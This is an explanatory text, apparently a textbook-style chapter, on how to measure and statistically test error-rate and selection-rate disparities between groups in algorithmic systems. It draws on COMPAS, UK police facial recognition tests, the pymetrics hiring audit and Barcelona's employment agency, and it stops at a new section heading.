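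The same formula can be used in reverse to find how an existing threshold weighs the two kinds of error. Amsterdam's welfare model referred people for investigation if they scored above 0.56. If its scores had been calibrated, that threshold would have implied that a needless investigation was about 1.27 times as bad as a missed case (0.56 ÷ 0.44). A good way to find out whether anybody chose that ratio is to ask officials whether they agree with it.

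### The procedure the model replaces

Agencies often defend a model's errors by comparing them with those of the people who did the job before, which is a fair comparison to ask for. If caseworkers had flagged 1,400 honest people in the same population and missed 200 frauds, keeping them instead of the invented model, which flagged 988 and missed 100, would mean more errors of both kinds.

Usually the comparison is less clear. Suppose the caseworkers flagged only 450 honest people but missed 250 frauds. The model catches 150 more frauds, worth £427,500, and flags 538 more honest people. Those extra flags cost £80,700 if only staff time counts and £511,100 if the claimants' losses count too. Whether the model is an improvement again depends on whose costs are included.

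The comparison can mislead in other ways. Caseworkers' mistakes are harder to count because nobody investigated the claims they let through, and a fair test needs both methods to judge the same cases against the same independently established outcomes. A method with a lower overall error rate can still have a higher one for a minority. Where people review the model's flags, the comparison should be between the old procedure and the model and its reviewers working together. Beating the old procedure is also a weak standard if a better alternative is available, as it was for the American hospitals whose model predicted cost when it could have predicted illness.

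People sometimes predict as well as software does. Some American courts consult COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, when they decide on bail or sentences. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave short descriptions of real defendants to people recruited online, most of whom presumably knew little about criminal justice. Their pooled predictions were right for 67% of defendants, compared with 65% for COMPAS. The descriptions left out race, yet among defendants who did not reoffend, the volunteers wrongly predicted that 37% of Black defendants and 27% of White defendants would. For COMPAS the figures were 40% and 25%. Using human judgement like theirs instead of COMPAS would have narrowed the racial gap from 15 percentage points to 10.

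### The COMPAS dispute

That gap had already started the best-known argument about group error rates. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them were charged with a new offence within two years. It counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
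|---|---|---|
| Base rate (reoffended within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS score was biased against Black defendants because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. A judge wants to know what a score means, and a higher-risk score meant much the same for both groups. In the table both sides used, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants with a higher-risk score went on to reoffend.

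Alexandra Chouldechova then showed why a better score would not have satisfied both of them. In her identity, the base rate, precision and false negative rate together determine the false positive rate. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 5%, 50 people commit fraud, and a model that catches 80% of fraud catches 40 of them. If its precision is 30%, those 40 are 30% of the people it flags, so it also flags about 93 of the 950 honest people, a false positive rate of 9.8%. In another group of 1,000 with a base rate of 10%, a model with the same precision and false negative rate catches 80 of the 100 people who commit fraud and flags about 187 of the 900 honest people, a false positive rate of 20.7%.

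When base rates differ, a model with the same precision and the same catch rate in both groups must wrongly flag a larger share of honest people in the group with more fraud, unless its precision is 100%. An agency could lower the second group's false positive rate to 9.8%, but at the same precision it would then catch only 38% of that group's fraud. Or it could improve the model for that group alone until it caught 80% of the fraud at the lower false positive rate. Precision there would then be 47.5%, so a flag would be more likely to be correct in that group than in the other. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores in 2016. They showed that, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, scores that are calibrated within each group cannot also have the same average across groups both for people who have the property and for people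 who do not.

Ms B's agency cannot use this result as an excuse. Fraud is equally common in its two groups, so the identity allows it to have equal precision and equal error rates at once. The result does apply in Broward County, but the base rates there are calculated from charges, and part of the difference between them may come from how police treat the two groups.

### Should error rates be equal?

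Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, made the best-known case for comparing error rates in a 2020 article. She argued that equal precision concerns what a judge should believe about a person with a given score, while fairness is usually about how people treat one another, and an accurate belief does not settle what to do. The ratio of false positives to false negatives is more relevant to treatment because it reflects how the system trades one kind of harm against the other. ProPublica counted 805 false positives and 532 false negatives among Black defendants (about 1.5 to 1), and 349 and 461 among White defendants (about 0.76 to 1). Hellman considers such a difference a reason to suspect unfairness, but not unfair in itself.

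A simpler argument starts from an honest claimant in the group with more fraud. If the base rates are 5% and 10%, honest people in her group are about twice as likely to lose their payments as honest people in the other group, even though they have behaved no differently. The fact that a flag is equally reliable in both groups explains this difference but doesn't compensate her for it. She faces a higher risk because of what others in her group did.

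The main objection to equalising error rates is that it can require unequal treatment. If the agency uses one threshold for everybody, it treats a wrong flag as equally serious whoever the claimant is, but error rates will still differ when one group has more people just above the threshold. To equalise them, the agency would normally need a separate threshold for each group, and some people with the same probability of fraud would then get different decisions because of their group. Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and others have made this argument. In many settings, the law would also be an obstacle to using separate thresholds.

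The philosopher Brian Hedden devised an example in which unfairness seems impossible. Everyone holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and a predictor predicts heads whenever that chance is above one half. In one room, 12 people hold coins marked 75% and 8 hold coins marked 12.5%. In another, 10 people hold coins marked 60% and 10 hold coins marked 40%. On average, each room gets ten heads and ten tails, and the predictor gets three of the tails wrong in the first room and four in the second. Its false positive rates are therefore 30% and 40%, even though it uses the best possible information about every person and ignores which room they are in. The base rates are equal, so Chouldechova's identity does not explain the difference.

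False positive rates are also easy to lower without helping anyone. If the agency ran its model on another 1,900 honest members of group B whose records were so plain that it flagged none of them, the group's false positive rate would fall from 12% to 6%, but Ms B and the other 227 would still be wrongly flagged.

These objections show that unequal error rates are not always unfair. They are much less useful to an agency that has to explain a gap, because an agency can often improve its scores, while nobody can improve on the mark on a coin. A sensible rule is to require the agency to find the cause of any gap above a certain size and show what removing it would involve.

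Someone still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable, and whether to measure it as a difference or a ratio. Error rates of 12% and 10% differ by two percentage points, or by a ratio of 1.2. For hiring and promotion, American employment regulators use a ratio called the four-fifths rule, which compares how often groups are selected. When rates are tiny, a ratio can exaggerate the gap, while a difference in points can make a hundredfold disparity look trivial. An agency that picks its measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one that it passes.

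### The Police National Database

In the autumn of 2024, British police chiefs had to make this kind of choice about a system already in use. The Police National Database lets forces share records and search for faces. An officer submits a photograph of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and software compares it with about 19 million photographs taken in police custody. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software, forces run around 25,000 such searches a month. The algorithm, made by Cognitec, gives each comparison a similarity score and lists the candidates that score above a threshold.

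The test report, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), uses a measure that is easy to misread. The false positive identification rate is

searches for people not in the database that return at least one candidate above the threshold ÷ all searches for people not in the database

An error rate of 5.5% for Black subjects means that 5.5% of searches suggested somebody when the person in the submitted photograph was Black and was not in the database. It does not mean that 5.5% of Black people in the database came under suspicion. A false match may harm the person in the database who is wrongly matched, and that person usually, but not always, belongs to the same group as the person in the photograph. A search that produces many wrong candidates still counts as one error.

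The National Physical Laboratory ran the test with photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. It ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database and 3,513 for people who were. The database held about 180,000 custody images, balanced by sex and ethnicity. The table gives false positive identification rates, and its last column gives the share of correct matches that the searches found.

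| Threshold | White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women | Correct matches found, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% | 99.8% |

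At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women was about a hundred times the 0.1% for White women. Only 60 Black women took part, and their rate has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the exact multiple is unreliable, but the gap is too wide to doubt. At 0.85, the differences in false positives were not statistically significant. At 0.90, there were no false positives, but the rate of correct matches now differed by group, at 98% for Asian, 91% for White and 87% for Black subjects. A missed match doesn't harm the person in the photograph, who may be an offender, but it harms the victim if police fail to solve the crime as a result.

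The mix of people police search for also matters. The National Physical Laboratory reweighted its searches to match the mix of people police arrest, using a threshold of 0.70. White men make up about 69% of those arrests but 29% of the top-ranked wrong candidates. For Asian men the shares are about 7% and 27%, and for Black women about 1% and 9%.

Internal documents show that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 (Mark Wilding and Daniel Boffey, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*). The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 lists of possible suspects to 3,500. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed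 the decision the following month.

The higher threshold had a real drawback for the forces, but its size is unclear. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 reduced the rate of correct matches by only 1.6 percentage points. If the operational change was similar, the much larger fall in lists returned in practice has two likely explanations. Many of the earlier lists may have contained only wrong people, in which case losing them was a benefit. Or blurred pictures from real cases may score so much lower than the volunteers' good photographs that the higher threshold also removed many correct candidates. We can't tell which from the published figures. The council could have found out by counting how often the right person dropped off the list in a sample of solved cases.

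The Home Office said that the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups in its search results only "in a limited set of circumstances". It also said that the results are intelligence, not evidence, and that a trained operator and then an investigating officer must examine every potential match and look for other evidence. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) reports that the association of Britain's police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, attributed the lack of known harm to luck more than design.

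Human review is a serious safeguard but a weak remedy for a gap between groups. The software picks out the faces that look most like the one in the photograph, so reviewers get the hardest comparisons, and more of them for some groups than for others. The laboratory did not test the reviewers, but the police inspectorate examined practice in 2026 and found that some investigators acted on matches without enough further checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

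The test results also suggest that the "limited set of circumstances" is broader than the phrase implies. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces use. But the Home Office says that at the operational setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach that rate, and at those thresholds false positives differed sharply by ethnicity. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, which creates more chances of a false match at any given threshold.

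Whether the gap was justified depends partly on what other software the police could have used. The tested software was old. Cognitec's error rate for West African women aged 65 and over, its worst-served group, fell from 1.9% to 0.5% between a 2018 update and a version submitted for testing in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Outside scrutiny also came late. Ministers knew of the bias by October 2024, according to an official answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page, but the ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it heard of the bias only in late November 2025.

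Cognitec's algorithm appears to be still in use. The government has bought a replacement from Idemia and originally expected it to be operational in 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, says that forces can introduce the new algorithm "from next year" and describes it as "without bias". The earlier Home Office *Summary* (2025) of the tests on Idemia's product claimed only that it has settings at which performance does not vary significantly between groups. Cognitec's false positive rates also met that standard at a setting of 0.85.

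## Testing whether a group's errors exceed chance

When the Home Office says that a product's performance does not vary significantly between groups, it is using "significantly" in the statistical sense. A gap between groups is statistically significant if a gap at least that large would rarely appear by chance in a system that worked equally well for both. Chance matters even at Ms B's agency, which knows the truth about all 10,000 claimants, because a biased output has to be systematic. Her complaint is therefore also about next year's claimants, and a gap that arose by chance this year would probably not recur.

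### Choices to make first

An investigator first identifies which error does the harm. Here, an honest claimant loses six weeks of payments when the model flags her, so the investigator measures the false positive rate, which excludes the 500 fraudulent claimants. For the American health model, which helped decide who got extra care, the relevant measure would have been the share of ill people the model missed.

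The investigator next chooses a comparison group. Group B's error rate is 2 percentage points higher than group A's, but only 1.6 points higher than the rate for all claimants, because group B's own errors help raise that overall rate to 10.4%. Either comparison is defensible, but the test is no longer fair if the investigator tries both and reports the more convenient one.

The investigator must also set the largest tolerable gap in advance. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, suggest looking at the gap that existed before the model came into use, such as the gap under standard medical care. The tolerated gap can also be zero.

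It makes sense to gather cases only after that. They need known outcomes, established with equal care in both groups, and the model must not have trained on them. They should be a random sample of the people the agency uses the model on, scored by the same version of the model on the same computing setup, since a verdict can change with the setup. Each person should count once. If one claimant applies six times and the model flags her each time, counting her six times will make the test's result look more certain than it should.

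### Group B against group A

The estimated gap is 12% − 10%, or 2 points. If the model really treated honest people in both groups alike, the best estimate of their shared false positive rate would be 988 out of 9,500, or 10.4%. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one sample to the next, would then be

√[0.104 × 0.896 × (1/7,600 + 1/1,900)] = 0.00783

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives the test statistic:

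z = 0.02 ÷ 0.00783 = 2.55

A z of 2.55 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up in about one sample in a hundred. By convention, a result is significant if p is below 0.05, which means a z above 1.96 or below -1.96, so group B's gap is significant. The p-value is calculated on the assumption that the model treats both groups alike, so it can't be the probability that this assumption is true, although people often read it that way.

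A 95% confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well, here 0.4 to 3.6 points. Its standard error is slightly larger, at 0.0082, because it uses each group's own rate instead of the shared one. The gap is probably real, but it could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate. If the agency had announced beforehand that it would tolerate a gap of 1 point, the investigator would have to test whether the true gap exceeds 1 point. The z would then be (0.02 − 0.01) ÷ 0.0082, or 1.22, well short of significance.

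Suppose the agency could investigate only a tenth as many people, 760 honest claimants in group A and 190 in group B, and found the same rates. The z would fall to 0.81, the p-value would rise to about 0.42, and the interval would run from −3.1 to 7.1 points. The model would treat group B no better than before, but the agency could truthfully report that it had found no significant difference.

### How many cases a test needs

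The chance that a test will detect a gap of a given size, if the gap exists, is its power. Investigators commonly aim for 80%. For two equally large groups and a tolerated gap of zero, the formula that Singh and colleagues give comes to

people needed in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88] ÷ 0.02² ≈ 3,840

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5% and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The terms in square brackets measure how much individual outcomes vary in each group. The formula gives the number of honest claimants needed in each group. Since 5% of claimants are fraudulent, the agency would have to establish whether roughly 4,040 claimants in each group are honest to find that many.

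The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so small gaps take large samples to detect. To show that a true gap of 2 points exceeds a tolerated gap of 1 point, the agency would need about 15,350 honest people in each group, four times as many. The total also depends on how the agency divides the sample between the groups. A random sample of its claimants would contain four people from group A for each one from group B, and would need about 12,570 honest people in total, instead of 7,680 with equal groups. Singh and colleagues show that the most efficient division makes each group's share proportional to the standard deviation of its outcomes, which here means close to half and half.

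With its 1,900 honest claimants in group B, the agency had about a 70% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points. With 190, it would have had about a 14% chance, so the smaller study would probably have given a reassuring result even if the gap was real.

### Correcting for the number of groups

An agency that checks race, sex, age, disability and their combinations soon runs dozens of tests. If it ran 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a model with no real gaps, it would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

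The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten groups, a gap counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.005. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm under 5%, but it misses many real gaps.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the gaps an investigator reports. She sorts the ten p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.005, the second with 0.010, the third with 0.015 and so on. She then finds the last p-value below its limit and reports that gap and every gap with a smaller p-value. Suppose the four smallest are 0.001, 0.011 (group B), 0.014 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.2. The third is the last to pass, so she reports three gaps, including group B's, even though 0.011 is above its own limit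 of 0.010. Under Bonferroni's correction she would report only the first.

### The Metropolitan Police test

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested the system for the National Physical Laboratory. In the test, 405 people walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about 4,000 times in all. Mansfield then ran the recordings against a watchlist of 178,000 custody photographs. This list produced more errors to study than the Met's real watchlists would have, since those had fewer than 10,000 photographs.

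The table shows how many people the software wrongly matched to someone on the list. Asian participants made 26% of the walks past the cameras, Black participants 29% and White participants 45%.

| Threshold | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 (final settings) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 |

The imbalance was significant at a threshold of 0.56 (p < 0.01) but not at 0.60, the software's default. One of Mansfield's criteria counted a system as equitable if the differences between groups were not statistically significant, so the system passed at 0.60 and above.

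The Met kept using the system, noting that it showed no statistically significant bias at 0.6 or higher, according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*. It also cited the test as evidence that its technology was free of bias, as Wilding (2026) reports in *The rise of facial recognition policing*. Pete Fussey, a researcher the Met had invited to observe its early trials, told The Guardian that the force was drawing decisive conclusions from just seven false matches, which he called "a weak statistical basis".

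The data support him. The software wrongly matched 3 of the 111 Black participants and none of the 170 White ones. Rough 95% intervals for the true rates run from 0.6% to 7.7% for Black people and from zero to 2.1% for White people. These results are compatible with no difference, and also with a rate for Black people more than ten times as high. They could even be read as weak evidence of bias. If false matches had fallen at random, the chance that none of the seven people wrongly matched would be White is about 1.5%. This comparison was chosen after seeing the result, so it proves little, but it counts against a claim that the system is free of bias.

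Another comparison in the same test fell just short of statistical significance. At 0.60, the system recognised Black women on the watchlist 83% of the time and everyone else 90% of the time, with a p-value of 0.051. This counts as equitable under the chosen criterion because the p-value is above 0.05. The interval for the 7-point gap runs from about zero to 14 points.

Mansfield did not correct for the number of comparisons, pointing out that a correction makes it easier to miss a real difference. This was the cautious choice, because in a test meant to reassure the public, missing a real difference is worse than reporting a false one.

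A better defence for the Met is that false matches are rare for everyone. Mansfield estimated that a watchlist of 10,000 would produce about one false match for every 6,000 passers-by, or roughly six in a crowd of 35,000. In court in January 2026, the Met's lawyer called misidentification "a vanishingly small problem", according to Wilding. A low overall error rate may be a good reason to accept the system, but it doesn't show how the errors are divided between groups. In Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* (2025), the campaign group says that 80% of the people wrongly flagged in the Met's later figures were Black. To test whether that share exceeds chance, one would need to know the number of false alerts and the racial makeup of the crowds.

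To support a claim of equal treatment, an investigator has to reverse the test and assume that the gap is larger than the tolerated one unless the data rule that out. Singh and colleagues recommend this version for internal audits that aim to conclude that a model is fair. If Ms B's agency tolerated a gap of 5 points, its full sample would pass, because the whole interval from 0.4 to 3.6 points lies below 5. The sample a tenth the size would fail, because its interval reaches 7.1. With errors as rare as the Met's, ruling out even a doubled error rate for one group would require several thousand different people in each group, but Mansfield had about a hundred Black participants.

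### Small groups

Many groups are too small to provide a sample of several thousand people, especially those defined by more than one characteristic, such as Black women over 50. A common shortcut is to apply the same limit to every group, such as calling any gap of more than 10 points unfair. For small groups, the result then depends heavily on chance.

In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) choose the test according to the amount of data. They compare the share of favourable predictions in a group with the share among everyone else, which gives four counts: favourable and unfavourable predictions, inside and outside the group. If each count is at least 30, they use a large-sample test much like the one for group B. Otherwise, they use a Bayesian method that starts by treating every possible mix of the four outcomes as equally likely, updates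 this with the actual counts, and draws many plausible mixes from the result. Each draw gives a gap between the two shares, and the method reports a difference if the middle 95% of these gaps excludes zero.

They also calculate how large a disparity must be before the test can detect it. If a model refuses 30% of people overall, it must refuse at least 6 people in a group of 10 before the test finds that the group is worse off. If it refuses 50% overall, it must refuse at least 9 of the 10. If it refuses 90%, the group must have at least 35 members, even if the model refuses all of them. At that rate, no result for a smaller group could be significant, so an agency's finding of "no significant disparity" for such a group reflects only the group's size.

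The researchers tried their method on two standard datasets, splitting each at random 20 times and training a new model on each split. For one small group of COMPAS defendants, a fixed limit of 10 points indicated unfairness in about half of the splits, while the new test gave the same result every time. For one large group in census data, the gap was within the fixed limit but statistically significant. With enough data almost any gap is significant, so investigators still need to decide how large a gap to tolerate. The method tests each group separately, so an investigator who runs it on dozens of groups also has to correct for the number of groups.

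### Overlapping groups and a new audit of COMPAS

Overlap between groups makes that correction harder. A Black woman of 23 counts as a woman, a Black defendant, a person under 25 and a member of every combination of these, so the error rates of these groups tend to rise and fall together. The Bonferroni correction does not account for this, so it is stricter than it needs to be.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, handle overlap between groups with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the audit data, in which the same person can appear more than once, and recalculate the gap for every group. Repeating this hundreds of times shows how much each gap varies by chance and which gaps vary together. The method needs only a model's predictions on cases held out from training, so an outside auditor can use it without seeing how the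 model works.

Cherian and Candès offer a stronger guarantee for certifying that a model works well enough for a set of groups than for flagging a group as badly treated, because a flag only prompts a closer look. To certify a model, they scale the groups' deviations so that tiny groups do not dominate, record the largest deviation in each repetition, and use these maxima to set the margin of error. In large samples, the chance that any of the resulting bounds is wrong is then 5%, or whatever level the auditor picks. To flag groups, they calculate a p-value for each one and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false flags. In simulations, the guarantees held well in large samples, but in one simulation with only 100 cases, false certificates occurred 14.5% of the time instead of the intended 10%.

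They applied both methods to ProPublica's records of 6,781 defendants, divided into about 50 groups by race, sex and age. They looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above the average, allowing an expected 10% of the flags to be false. Among Black defendants, the disparity was concentrated in the young. But the method also flagged nearly every other group of defendants under 25, so part of what looked like a racial gap in 2016 was associated with age.

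They used the same data to check the company's defence that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both races. They found, with 90% confidence, that Black defendants with high-risk scores were at least 1.87 points more likely to reoffend than White defendants with high-risk scores. On this measure, the score was not harsher on Black defendants as a whole. However, when they looked for groups whose high-risk scores were at least 5 points less reliable than average, they flagged women, women under 25 and White women under 25. ProPublica and Northpointe had argued about race for years, but neither measure flagged a group defined by race alone.

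### The four-fifths rule

In American hiring, the best-known test concerns selection rates. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, applies guidelines from 1978 under which regulators calculate

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

A ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, a difference large enough to deserve scrutiny. This is the four-fifths rule. Regulators also look for statistical significance, using the same z-test as for group B but with selection rates in place of error rates. (A 2025 executive order has put this whole approach to discrimination under review, and its future is unclear.)

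A selection rate is the share of a group that was selected, whether or not those decisions were right. If an employer selects 50% of one group and 35% of another, the ratio is 0.7, which counts as adverse impact under the rule even if everyone rejected would have failed at the job. If the employer selects exactly half of each group, the ratio is 1, even if it chooses the best people from one group and picks at random from the other. An impact ratio therefore can't show that any particular rejection was an error. The rule is still useful because employers rarely find out how the people they rejected would have performed, so a regulator might never get error rates.

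The rule's result also depends on which outcome counts as being selected. Ms B's agency flags 13.5% of all claimants in group A and 15.4% in group B, whether correctly or not. If not being flagged is the favourable outcome, the selection rates are 86.5% and 84.6%, and their ratio is 0.98, well above 0.8. The agency could double its flag rate in group B, to 30.8%, before the ratio fell to 0.8.

### Four million job applications

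Pymetrics, which sold hiring software, had passed the four-fifths rule in its own published analysis. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports a new analysis of the company's records, which cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company could not edit or veto the research.

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to tell at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. The model recommended anyone who scored above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers treat these as rejections because a position attracted about 2,400 applications and few employers would read the ones the model did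 not recommend.

Across all applications, every group's impact ratio was above 0.8, as the company had reported. But the guidelines apply to each job separately, and a company's overall rates could be equal even if it recommended only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses. So the researchers tested each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. The last two columns give the share of these positions with adverse impact, before and after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

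| | Recommended overall | Ratio to White rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The correction removes nearly all the findings for Hispanic applicants, most of which could have been due to chance. For Black applicants, 10.62% of positions still show adverse impact. These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black people (39,986), and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. For Asian applicants, the affected positions received 14.74% of applications. If pymetrics had recommended every group for these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, it would have recommended another 11,513 applications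 from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people.

The games contain no names or addresses, and pymetrics tried to remove group differences from each model before releasing it. The true number of affected positions may be higher, since about 60% of applicants did not state their race and the researchers left out positions where too few did. The researchers found adverse impact, but they had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so they cannot say how many of the extra rejections were mistakes.

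They also tested whether the same people were repeatedly rejected. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If each position had rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, these figures would have been roughly 3% and 0.02%. The researchers' own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, was also well below what they observed (p < 0.001).

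One reason is that pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days. If an applicant played in a way that most models scored poorly, every employer they applied to in that period used the same results. In 42 cases, employers shared a single model, so applying to another of them gave the applicant no new chance of passing. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies that did not share one screening system. The share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce (p = 0.69).

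The researchers had 939 real applicants scored by 495 of the company's models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models. But people do not apply for every job. When the simulation limited applicants to positions like those they had actually applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 applications would have been enough.

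Comparing racial groups would not identify these people, because the trait they share is how they play the games. It is unknown whether the model is wrong about them. If it is, the harm is much greater than that of one wrong rejection, because they face the same error at one employer after another.

### Barcelona's employment agency

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a system where people make most of the decisions. At Barcelona Activa, the city's employment service, an analyst turns each vacancy into search terms, runs them on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and picks a shortlist from the results. The audit covers about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs between 2017 and 2022.

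Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, but the difference was not significant. Shortlisting rates by type of vacancy looked different.

| Vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
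| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The gaps were significant (p < 0.001) in the two higher salary bands and in full-time work, which are the jobs that matter most for a career. The widest gap by age was between women and men aged 46 to 55, with a ratio of 0.77. The data included no one aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Comparing selection rates cannot detect the exclusion of people who are not in the records.

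The shortlisting figures differ from the equal hiring figures partly because shortlisting comes before hiring and the employer makes the final choice. The tests also count each pairing of a candidate with a vacancy, so a candidate who matched many vacancies counts many times and the p-values are probably too small. This is unlikely to explain gaps of 2 or 3 percentage points in a dataset of this size, but it matters for the small groups. Non-binary candidates were shortlisted in 3.51% of their 285 records, compared with 11.89% for men. Galdón-Clavell treats that result as indicative only.

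Pooling the data hid the gaps in both cases, across employers for pymetrics and across kinds of work in Barcelona. (Official guidance on New York City's hiring-audit law appears to tell auditors to pool data from different employers.) But anyone who divides the data in enough ways will find a gap somewhere, so the divisions need a reason. For pymetrics, the reason is that the law treats each job separately. In Barcelona, it is that pay and hours matter to anyone looking for work.

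The result also depends on when the audit is done. Over the five years, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, while both rates roughly halved. Auditors examining the same service in 2017 and 2022 would have reached different conclusions, and both could have been right.

### The cause of a significant gap

The pymetrics results came directly from its models, so Bommasani and colleagues know which system produced the gap, but not why. Galdón-Clavell can't tell whether the platform, the analysts or the mix of candidates produced the difference, because the records do not separate their effects. The records also omit candidates' qualifications and experience, which might account for some of the difference.

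If this information exists, an investigator can repeat the test among people who are alike in the relevant respect. If irregular earnings account for group B's whole gap, honest claimants divide as follows.

| | Group A: wrongly flagged | Group B: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Steady earnings | 456 of 5,700 (8%) | 76 of 950 (8%) |
| Irregular earnings | 304 of 1,900 (16%) | 152 of 950 (16%) |
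| Everyone | 760 of 7,600 (10%) | 228 of 1,900 (12%) |

The overall gap still has a z of 2.55, but there is no gap within each row. A doctoral thesis by Ferrara (2026), *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, develops a general version of this check for systems that rank people. It removes the parts of the ranking and the protected characteristic that the task-relevant features can predict, then tests whether the remainders are still related.

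Someone has to decide which features are relevant, and that choice can hide bias as easily as reveal it. Suppose the agency's investigators had spent years scrutinizing people with irregular earnings more closely because many of those people belonged to group B. Comparing only people with similar earnings would then make the gap disappear even though the unfairness remained.

A disparity may be unjustified even when its cause is well understood. American law treats adverse impact as grounds for an investigation, without assuming that the employer did anything illegal. One question is then whether another procedure would have served the employer as well with less harm. Bommasani and colleagues could not answer it for pymetrics because they did not see what alternatives the company had, but Ms B's agency knows its own. Data on more claimants would narrow the interval around the 2 points, but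 the agency would still have to explain why it never asked people with irregular earnings for a payslip.

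## What a group's error rate says about one person

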